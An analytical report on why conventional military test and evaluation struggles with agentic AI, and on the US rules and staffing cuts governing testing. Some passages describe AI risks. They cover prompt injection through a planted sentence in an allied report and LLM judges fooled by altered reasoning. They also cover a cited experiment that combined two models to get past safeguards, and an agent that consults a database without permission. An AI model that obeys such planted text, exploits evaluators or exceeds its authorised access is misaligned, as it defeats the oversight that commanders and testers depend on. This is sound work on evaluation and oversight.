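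They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary system that tracks every unit in a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another, made an hour before the main attack, reassigns the unit screening it. A screening unit watches for the enemy and gives early warning. The first proposal is routine and the second could be a disaster, but both have the same form, since each moves a unit from one task to another. A test designer who sorts actions by form would put them in a single class and test only one. If that was the maintenance proposal, the system would pass, and the test record would appear to cover the screening unit as well.

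Putting screening units in a class of their own would not be enough, because moving the same unit a day earlier, with a replacement on its way, might be sensible. The danger comes from the combination of unit, timing and plan, and the plan is different in every operation. There are too many combinations to list. If each of 30 units could move to any of ten other tasks, there would be 300 single moves and 27 million sequences of three. The tester also needs to know what the system is allowed to do. Its software tools determine only what it can do, and the commander may never have decided whether it may move the screening force. Until someone decides, the tester has no standard by which to fail the second proposal.

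Testers also assume they can specify the system's inputs in advance. In another of the imaginary scenarios, a system maintains a picture of all the ships around a naval task group. It can draw on shipborne radar, surveillance aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports, and it chooses which of these sources to query based on where it estimates the picture has gaps.

Suppose testers find that this system places 90 per cent of ships correctly when the radar is clear and 70 per cent when it is jammed. In a conventional test, the same sensors would feed the system in both cases, so the testers could attribute the 20-point drop to poor radar data. This system may react to the jamming by requesting data from the submarine instead of the aircraft, so the information it collects may also differ between the two sets of runs. The drop is still a fair measure of the total effect of jamming with those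 sensors available, but the testers cannot tell whether to improve the radar or the way the system chooses its sources. They could separate the two causes by fixing the choice of sensors in some runs, but those runs would not test the system as the navy will use it, with the system choosing its own sensors.

A more serious problem is that the system assesses the completeness of its own picture. If it detects no gap in an area, it requests no more information there, and the commander may not be able to tell an empty stretch of sea from an unchecked one. Testers on a range can compare the picture with the true position of every ship, but in war there is no complete record of those positions, so somebody would need to check the picture with sensors that the system does not control.

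An enemy could also exploit the material that the system retrieves. Language models sometimes treat text they find as an instruction, so a sentence planted in an allied report could redirect the system. Checking the format of incoming reports would not catch it, since the sentence could be well formed.

Established testing also assumes that a system's connections to databases, sensors and other software are fixed before deployment, and testers check them against a list. But agentic systems may acquire new tools and partners in service. Richard and colleagues imagine a coalition in which one country connects its own system to a shared one, which immediately makes the certified list out of date. The new system also brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules, so the connection changes who exchanges information with whom and which country is responsible for what, possibly without any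 national authority's agreement.

### Repeatable behaviour, current evidence and stable objectives

Repeating a trial is informative if each run is an independent sample of the same process, and the formulas for trial counts assume this. Language models can give different answers to the same question even on settings that users expect to remove the randomness. In an agentic system, one step's output becomes the next step's input, so small differences can grow. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time would complete 82 per cent of its runs without a mistake if its errors were independent. But an early mistake may cause several more, or the agent may notice it and recover, so testers can't calculate the success rate of a whole run from the success rates of its steps.

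As a result, two headquarters could give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans without either making a mistake. Testers can judge each plan on its merits, but to judge the system they also have to measure how much its plans vary and how long it takes to produce them.

Military testers usually assume that their evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change, such as a new software version. An agent with a memory can change without any such declaration. When one officer relieves another on watch, the naval system described above hands over its observations and inferences without distinguishing between them. After several watches, a guess about a ship's destination might look like an established fact. The version number would be the same as on the day of the test, so nothing would prompt anyone to repeat the test. The navy could freeze the system's memory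 to keep it as tested, but then the system could not remember the situation from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

Testers also need a stable objective to judge behaviour against. Agentic systems break a broad goal into smaller ones and reorder them as the situation changes. Suppose a system that coordinates several levels of command suddenly gives fuel deliveries priority over air defence. It may have received new intelligence or misinterpreted what the commander wants, but the units receive the same order in both cases. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure whether an agent is drifting from its goal, but Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for telling drift from sensible adaptation. Testers can partly address this by recording what information the system had when it changed its priorities. If nothing relevant had changed, the new priority is suspicious.

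### Parts, wholes and human supervisors

Engineers test components first and then the assembled system, so that later tests can focus on how the parts interact. This saves a lot of work if a component behaves in the assembly much as it did alone. Even for simpler systems, early test results can predict later performance poorly. Wallin (2025) notes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate with its performance in operations.

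The link is weaker still between agents, because they often communicate in ordinary language and no specification fixes what one will tell another. In the planning scenario, separate agents work out supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the supply plan places the troops in one location on Tuesday and the strike plan places them in another. Testing any one agent would not reveal the fault, which appears only when the plans are combined. Human staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to one another, but the system has replaced those conversations.

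Some experimental evidence supports this concern, although it does not come from military headquarters. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who tried to obtain harmful outputs from two AI models. They succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone, but 43 per cent of the time when they used the two in combination. This was a deliberate attack, not an accidental failure, but it shows that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

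The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system, which requires understanding what it is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time to act. An agentic system that continuously proposes new tasks will probably produce most of its proposals when the fighting is most intense and officers have the least time to read them. A high approval rate would not show that supervision works, because officers approve more proposals both when the system improves and when they stop checking. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record what officers reject and why. They identify the problem but do not assess how to solve it. The evidence from experiments with people concerns when service members rely on AI too much or too little.

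### From tested to fielded behaviour

These failures weaken the argument that a system will perform in the field much as it did in testing, which Richard and colleagues consider the weak link in the assurance case. The test results themselves mostly remain valid. But even if the naval system placed 90 per cent of the ships correctly on the range, testers still have to show that it will do something similar at sea. They observe a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at selected points and with particular measures. To apply the result in the field, they need reasons to believe that all four match real use. The system's memory may have changed since the test, it may have access to different sensors, the enemy may do something that no test scenario contained, and a good score for placing ships may not mean that the commander understood the situation.

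Human staff officers also break these assumptions. They choose their own sources, remember what happened last week and give different answers to the same problem, yet armed forces rely on them. This is a reasonable argument against demanding perfect evidence about AI systems. But armed forces have long experience of how officers fail, and can train them, question them and hold them responsible. Officers also tend to make different mistakes, whereas headquarters using systems built on the same model could all make the same mistake at once.

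### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues found no adequate support in the public record for broad claims about agentic systems, such as that a planning system is reliable. They think testers could support narrower claims as testing methods mature.

Testers can limit a claim about a system to a narrow operating envelope, such as advising one brigade on its supplies. Developers of self-driving cars do something like this by stating the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle and then testing a sample of those conditions. This is harder in war because the enemy will try to create conditions outside the envelope.

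Testers can judge an agent's steps as well as its final answer. An agent might recommend the right route after consulting a database without permission, and it would still pass a test that checked only the route. Checking every step takes a long time, so some researchers use another language model as the judge. These judges can be fooled. In one experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

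Commanders may find it particularly useful to know that a system cannot take certain actions. Developers can place a checking program between the model and its tools to block forbidden actions. For example, a rule could require the commander's approval to move any screening unit within six hours of an attack. Testers would then no longer have to sample millions of reassignments to rule out this disaster. They would only have to show that the checker recognises every case the rule covers, which is a more conventional software problem. But such rules protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated, and an instruction like "support the commander's intent" is too vague to turn into a rule.

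Testers can measure how much a system varies from run to run by repeating the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Without this baseline, they can easily mistake noise for a real effect. In one comparison, the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. With a baseline, testers can also look for changes in a system after it is fielded. They can keep a frozen copy of the certified version, give it some of the inputs the fielded system receives, and compare the two.

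Some of the evidence therefore arrives only after deployment, and commanders have to revisit the decision to field the system as new evidence comes in. Those designing a staged deployment need to decide how long test evidence should remain valid. Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has publicly validated them in a military headquarters. Even with a good baseline and a frozen copy of the system for comparison, testers do not yet know how large a change in behaviour should trigger retesting.

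## What do the rules require before an AI system is fielded?

The Pentagon's rule on retesting weapons is part of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, a weapon must be retested after any change to its operating state, including one that results from machine learning. Testers then have to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Taken literally, this would mean monthly tests for a weapon whose developers retrain its model every month, and almost continuous testing for one that learns in the field. The rule sets no threshold for how large a change must be to require retesting, so programme offices presumably have to set their own.

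### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does, not by how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A supervised autonomous weapon is one that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a guided missile that steers itself to a chosen ship, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

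The directive permits autonomous weapons, though news reports sometimes describe it as a ban. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the US government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible. A commander could exercise this judgment without manual control, by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

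The directive requires testers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the damage they cause. These standards are demanding for a learned model. But the directive sets no maximum error rate or required number of trials, so one programme could require 59 trials without a failure and another 299.

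The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or anything that is not a weapon system. The Navy's mine-hunting drones are unarmed, so only the ordinary test policies apply to them.

### Two senior reviews and how a weapon can skip them

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees developmental testing. A working group that includes the operational test office and the Chief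 Digital and AI Office advises the approving officials, but the test office does not have a vote.

The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from these reviews. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and another covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemptions make some sense, since navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades and a person may be too slow to approve each shot. All these weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

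The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive one or both reviews in cases of urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported when the department revised the directive in 2023. The testing requirements still apply, at least on paper. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, part of the yearly defence policy law, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long the waiver should last.

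Congress therefore learns of a waiver after the fact and cannot block it under this provision. The notice does not have to include test results, so a committee could learn that a weapon's review was waived without learning how well the weapon performed in tests. The Pentagon must also send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the same law adds legal reviews to that report.

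Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lawfare. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

### A program that ranks targets

Suppose a brigade uses a program that combines drone video with radar, finds 200 vehicles and ranks them by military value. An officer has an hour to review the top 40, which allows 90 seconds for each, and approves them all. A guided missile then strikes each one. If one in ten of the program's proposals is wrong, four missiles hit something that was not a valid target.

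The missiles count as semi-autonomous because an officer selected the targets, so they need no senior review. The program fires nothing, so it can count as a decision-support system rather than a weapon, which puts it outside the directive. Each missile may have worked exactly as it did in testing, because the errors came from software that the directive's tests did not have to cover.

If the brigade removes the approval step and the program sends its top 40 targets straight to the missiles, the program and the missiles together become an autonomous weapon, because they select and engage targets without further human action. They then need both senior reviews, even though the model, its error rate and the four mistaken strikes are the same. The directive has different rules for the two arrangements on the assumption that the officer's approval adds something. Testing that assumption requires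 experiments with people.

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Bondar and Mande propose a wider definition. They argue that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the force, although the software that commands it may choose the target. They would count any software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover the program once the brigade removes the approval step, but not the version with an officer who approves everything, because that officer still intervenes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

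Other rules could partly fill the gap. The general duty to test applies to the ranking program, although the Pentagon's manual on operational testing would not cover the program if it used a language model. The defence policy law for 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That framework could apply to a ranking model whether or not the model counts as a weapon.

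### What Memorandum 11 adds

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It covers AI throughout the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its section on assurance requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to support this.

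Its definition of robustness is demanding because a robust system must maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The radar networks that lost most of their accuracy in new scenes would fail this standard. A system may be able to meet it only if testers define a modest level of performance, such as stopping safely, that the system must maintain everywhere.

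The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to stop suppliers from disabling or restricting their products, but the rule should also help testers. If a supplier could replace the model behind a planning system without the government's knowledge, earlier test results would be for a system no longer in use. However, the memorandum does not make retesting a condition of approval.

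Officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to send two White House advisers standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House wants the methods at "appropriate classification levels" and published only where appropriate, so some may remain secret. A separate plan for computing resources should include a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum also orders agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available without delay and gives them the same 120 days to speed up purchasing. It does not explain what should happen when a model is ready to buy before testers know how to evaluate it.

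The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. By early December, no revised text appeared to be public and there was no reliable public report that the department had issued one, so it is unknown whether the testing requirements have changed or will change. The defence committees may learn of a change before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

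### Buying software and testing it early

The Pentagon buys much of its AI as software. In 2020 it introduced the software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules for programmes that release frequent updates, and has since made it the main route for software. In the planning phase, a programme office writes several strategies, including one for testing. In the execution phase, developers build, test and release the software in short cycles, beginning with a basic version that users can try. This suits AI better than a single large test at the end, because each new model can go through the same automated tests as the previous one.

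The February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems advises government test teams on what to do within such cycles. The Department of Defense wants testers to join a project while its developers are still experimenting. A tester who joins early could, for example, ask the mine detector's developers to set aside images from a rocky seabed before they use all of them for training. Otherwise, the tester might have to pay for another survey.

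The guidebook also says testers should help write requirements that they can test in practice. "Miss fewer than one mine in 1,000" is clear, but supporting it takes 2,995 trials without a miss. If the programme can run only 300, the testers need to point this out before anyone signs the contract. They might then agree on a less ambitious requirement, or find evidence that does not depend on live trials. The guidebook recommends getting such evidence from formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has certain properties. Proving that a drone's control software will never release a weapon outside a set area is much more realistic than proving that its camera will recognise every truck.

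Testers should also influence how units plan to use the system. If early trials show that crews can't check the detector's alarms quickly enough, the Navy could slow the drones or add a second sailor before it settles on its procedures. The guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions, so testers of a language model that advises commanders have to adapt guidance written mainly for other models.

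### A scenario test of the pathway

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether a programme office following the pathway would find enough guidance to buy an AI system. They imagined an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and that has to run near the front with poor communications. As a control, they imagined ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase and looked for relevant guidance in five areas. The guidance came from about 20 main documents, including purchasing instructions, service rules and supplements on AI.

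They rated coverage as explicit if the documents gave a direct instruction, assigned a responsibility, or specified required content or a trigger for a decision. Coverage was partial if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was none worth the name. For the targeting program, they found:

| Area | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Details specific to AI are in supplements, not in the core instructions |
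| Data | Partial | No minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Maintenance after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed checkpoint to confirm that people can override the system |

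The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner in all five areas. This suggests that the weaknesses come from applying the pathway to AI, and not just from vague rules for software in general.

Even the explicit rating for testing depends on documents that a programme office could overlook. The core instructions require a test strategy and encourage reusable automated tests. They are less specific about acceptance criteria for AI, the results a system must achieve before the government accepts it. A flight planner should return the same route for the same weather and fuel figures, so a tester can compare the route with the right answer. For the targeting program, someone has to decide how often it must be right, in which conditions, and how much its answers may vary. Guidance on these questions is in supplements by the Chief Digital and AI Office, and a programme office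 that doesn't know about them might run each test once and record a pass.

The lack of triggers for retraining and renewed approval could do more damage. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme might treat a substantially changed model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. If the targeting program then began making mistakes, investigators without the missing records might also be unable to tell whether the cause was bad data, an attack or a fault in the code. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on training data and explicit triggers for retraining a model, withdrawing an update and renewing approval.

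Their analysis has limits. Only one of them did the rating, because he had the experience in defence purchasing, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. They also studied only documents, and an experienced programme office may already set its own triggers in practice. Their list of main documents omits the December 2024 manual on operational testing and the 2025 guidebook, so it may understate how much guidance exists. But a busy programme office would have to find these two documents as well, which if anything supports their main complaint.

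### Legal reviews and allied rules

Military lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military target.

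The legal review of an AI-enabled weapon depends on test results. A lawyer can't tell from a drone's design whether it distinguishes tanks from tractors, and a result from open desert may not hold in a village. Under the words "some or all circumstances", a lawyer can approve the weapon for the desert only, much like limiting it to an operating envelope. Retraining raises the same problem for the lawyer as for the tester, because the approval rests on evidence about an older model. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only ranks targets is a means or method of warfare, so the program in the brigade example might not be subject to this review either.

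Britain has ratified the protocol and conducts these reviews. In 2024 its Ministry of Defence also issued Joint Service Publication 936, a policy on dependable AI that applies to defence AI in general, whether or not a system counts as a weapon. British defence standards have long required a safety case, an assurance case about safety, for complex equipment. Unlike a list of required tests, this approach obliges a programme to explain why its test results apply in the field.

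NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to test AI systems for well-defined uses throughout the systems' lives. Members apply this principle through their own procedures, and NATO does not approve their weapons. If two allies connect systems that each has tested separately, the principle alone does not determine who must test the combination. An American-led declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, contains a similar commitment but is not legally binding.

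### Too loose, too slow or poorly enforced?

Critics who consider the American rules too loose object mainly that they are vague and narrow in scope. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the revised directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it "an inadequate response" to the legal, ethical and security risks. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS article, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the department would rush the next revision without considering the consequences. A defence official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but it is not required by the directive, which permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

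The Trump administration considers the rules too slow. In Memorandum 11, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed AI, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy gives officials the power to waive other requirements. Bondar and Mande add that Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each attack, so continued caution has drawbacks. Their argument for experimenting sooner is serious, but they give no example of a weapon that Directive 3000.09 delayed. They attribute most of the American lag to top-down planning and to services that each build their own software. So little information about the senior reviews is public that it is hard to show the reviews have slowed anything.

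Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology. On this view, the existing rules may be adequate if the department applies them. There is good evidence that the department has followed through poorly on its wider plans for responsible AI. As Oliverio reported, GAO found 29 of the 64 planned efforts incomplete in April 2026, and the council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. But this does not show that any programme broke the directive, and there is no public record of compliance that would show whether any did.

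The claim that the rules leave a gap in coverage is better supported than the claims that they cause excessive delay or are widely violated, because anyone can check it against the published rules. A program that ranks targets can contribute to a mistaken strike as directly as a missile can, yet it can be fielded without the tests and senior reviews that an autonomous weapon would need. Stricter enforcement of the directive would not close this gap.

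The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would write the directive's reviews into law and add criteria for testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also require systems to record how they selected targets, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. The central record could give testers data on failures too rare to appear in a few hundred trials. The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive opponents, although the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon.

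## Why do test organisations fall behind the systems they test?

Before the trials in an operational test can start, a test agency has to write a plan, get it approved, book a range and train a crew. Afterwards, analysts have to interpret the results and write a report. The time this takes varies widely, since a warship needs far more preparation than a software tool. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies each release a new or updated model every few months.

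Suppose a test takes four months to plan, one to run and three to report. A company releases a new model every three months, and the military installs each one a month after its release. If planning to test the first model starts on the day it comes out, the second replaces it just as the trials begin. When the report arrives after eight months, troops are already using the third.

Shortening the trials would barely help, because even one-day trials would produce a report only in month seven, when the third model goes in. Reusing an old plan saves more time because trials could start on the day of release, but a report that takes three months would still arrive just as the second model replaces the first. If the testers also cut reporting to two weeks, commanders would have the results for most of the three months in which they use the model. Most of the delay in this example comes from planning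 and reporting, so its length depends heavily on how many people are available to write plans, approve them and judge the results.

### The 30-day target

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves testers even less time. The Department of War (2026), the strategy's name for the Department of Defense, wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The Chief Digital and AI Office has to arrange this with vendors, and the ability to deliver on time becomes a main criterion for choosing a model. Any testing has to fit into the same 30 days as security approval and installation.

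The strategy also tells officials to "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the strategy treats testing itself as one of the obstacles, although read literally the instruction could mean removing obstacles to testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials.

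The board therefore can't cancel the operational tests that the law requires for major weapon programmes. It could presumably waive rules that exist only in the department's manuals, such as the rule that testers keep a data set hidden from developers. Such rules are the main testing requirements for many smaller AI tools. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or record the evidence it considered.

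Hegseth also wants the AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Usage and mission impact are to guide most decisions about future funding. Officials could define mission impact to include accuracy, but usage could easily mislead them. A headquarters might use a planning tool all day because it is fast, without anyone checking how often its plans are wrong.

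Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to set the new standard for speed. They include Agent Network and Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up simulation. Each project had to give its first demonstration by July 2026, with the intended users taking part. By early December there appeared to be no public account of whether any of the seven had met the deadline. The strategy requires monthly progress reports only to senior officials, so the lack of a public account doesn't show that the projects failed, but outsiders cannot tell whether faster deployment produced anything that worked.

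### Fewer testers and a shorter list

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any work that duplicated other work or that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO published the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
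| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two thirds of these posts within a month and had regained about a quarter of the losses by January. Cyber assessment recovered almost completely, while land warfare kept only 5 of its 19 posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office started with more civilian posts (126, of which 106 were filled) and was cut to the same 30. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the office lost most of its posts on either count.

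The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about three programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and just under four by January 2026. If the list had stayed at 265, the January figure would have been nearly six. These ratios are rough because the count of posts includes administrative staff, excludes military personnel and may include vacancies.

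Breaking Defense reports that the office removed 90 programmes after Hegseth's order because the department had cancelled some and merged others, and the office decided the rest no longer needed oversight. A cancelled programme leaves nothing to test, and a merged one may still get the same scrutiny under another name. The third reason is the one that matters for troops, and without a number for each reason, nobody can work out how much oversight they have lost.

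The timing suggests that the test office shortened its list deliberately. In an October 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lawmakers wrote that Hegseth had told Warren on 5 August that the list contained 251 programmes. Two days later, the test office removed 94 from the list on its website. It may have been deleting programmes that had ended months earlier, or fitting the list to its smaller staff. The letter also cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for adding Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, to the list, but it offers no other evidence of this motive.

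The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in areas of warfare where they lacked expertise. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which is unfortunate for AI because jamming is an obvious way to push a drone or sensor outside its operating envelope. The staff had a reason to stress the harm, since their office had just lost most of its posts, but they are also in the best position to know which tests they no longer have time to study. GAO concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but had left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle.

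Even before the cuts, the office oversaw relatively few of the programmes meant to move fastest. Many of these use the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route for quick prototyping and fielding that skips several of the traditional steps. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of them. Yet *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 such efforts. The office's staff worried that the services could choose this route partly to avoid operational and live-fire tests. AI systems that change quickly are natural candidates for the faster route, so they may get less independent testing even though their rapid changes mean they need more.

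### The public test reports

On 30 July 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a non-profit watchdog, found on 17 August that the files were still on the site for anyone who knew where to look, and republished them.

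A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, because a language model could read 25 years of reports and list the recurring faults of every radar or vehicle much faster than a team of analysts. But foreign intelligence services had decades to copy the old reports, so hiding them now can achieve little. Restricting access would mainly protect future reports, which would show whether AI systems pass their tests.

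POGO also argues that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on its distribution, and another requires the department to publish its mandatory reports to Congress. The pass rates for fiscal 2025, when only 4 of 11 systems proved effective, come from one of these reports. If only Congress received later reports, outsiders could not calculate the rates for those years.

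### An oversight office with three people

A small division of the Chief Digital and AI Office leads the Pentagon's work on trustworthy AI, which the department calls Responsible AI. Officials told GAO that the division's tasks include assessment, testing and monitoring, and removing policy barriers. The division can produce methods and tools for the many AI projects that the operational test office never sees, but it does not replace that office.

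Seven of the division's ten posts were still vacant in February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill them while the AI office was restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October findings. The department's 2022 plan was meant to supply tools and processes for trustworthy AI, but in April, after nearly four years, 29 of its 64 efforts were still incomplete. That count gives every effort the same weight, so it doesn't show whether the 35 finished ones were the important ones.

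The council that coordinates this work went a long time without meeting, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. This suggests that the division had too few people to write guidance and organise meetings at the same time. Four parts of the department told GAO that working together could have helped with problems they had during the break. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council has since resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting how often it should meet. The department agreed to write one and to address the division's staffing.

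GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including work on target recognition and agentic AI. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Four had not identified operational risks, and four said none of their requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI.

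These answers date from the summer of 2025, and GAO warned that they do not represent the department as a whole. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because if nobody checks a system's output, the first sign of falling accuracy may be a missed mine or a mistaken strike.

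### Ranges, data and access to models

Some delays would remain even with more staff, because live trials need a range and a range can host only so many at once. Jamming is especially hard to test because it can disturb civilian radio and navigation outside the range. The AI test range planned under Memorandum 11 would add capacity if Congress funds it. Simulation through Ender's Foundry could cover some of the testing, but testers would still need live trials to check the simulator.

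Test data can be just as hard to access. The operational test office relied on a repository run under contract by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre. After Hegseth's order, work on a support contract stopped, which disrupted access to the data for about two months. That is most of the service life of a model used for only three months. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository.

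The January strategy could help because it requires the services to catalogue their data and gives anyone who refuses a request from the AI office seven days to justify the refusal. A team testing a mine detector might then obtain sonar images from another programme instead of paying for a new survey. But the AI office can also order the release of data to any cleared user with a valid purpose. Developers could qualify, so testers would need an exception for hidden test sets, which would lose their value if developers could obtain them.

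Many AI systems will run on classified networks, where testers have fewer tools. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available there. The operational test office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Testing a planning tool on an open network is a poor substitute, because the tool would not have the secret reports it will use in operation.

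Testers also know too little about the models that companies sell. The Air Force told GAO that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This limits what testers can learn. For example, government testers could not repeat Shaya's retraining experiment on a finished commercial model. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on also cannot rule out that the data included the test questions.

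Contracts could give testers more access, but only if the people who write them know what to ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that five federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, had trouble finding experts, protecting their rights to data, and arranging early testing and continuous evaluation. Some agencies buy AI as a service, so the vendor continually supplies outputs instead of delivering a finished product. The Department of Defense was not systematically recording what its offices had learned from such purchases, including which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked. An office could sign a contract without access to the vendor's model even after another office had secured that access. The department has agreed to start collecting this information.

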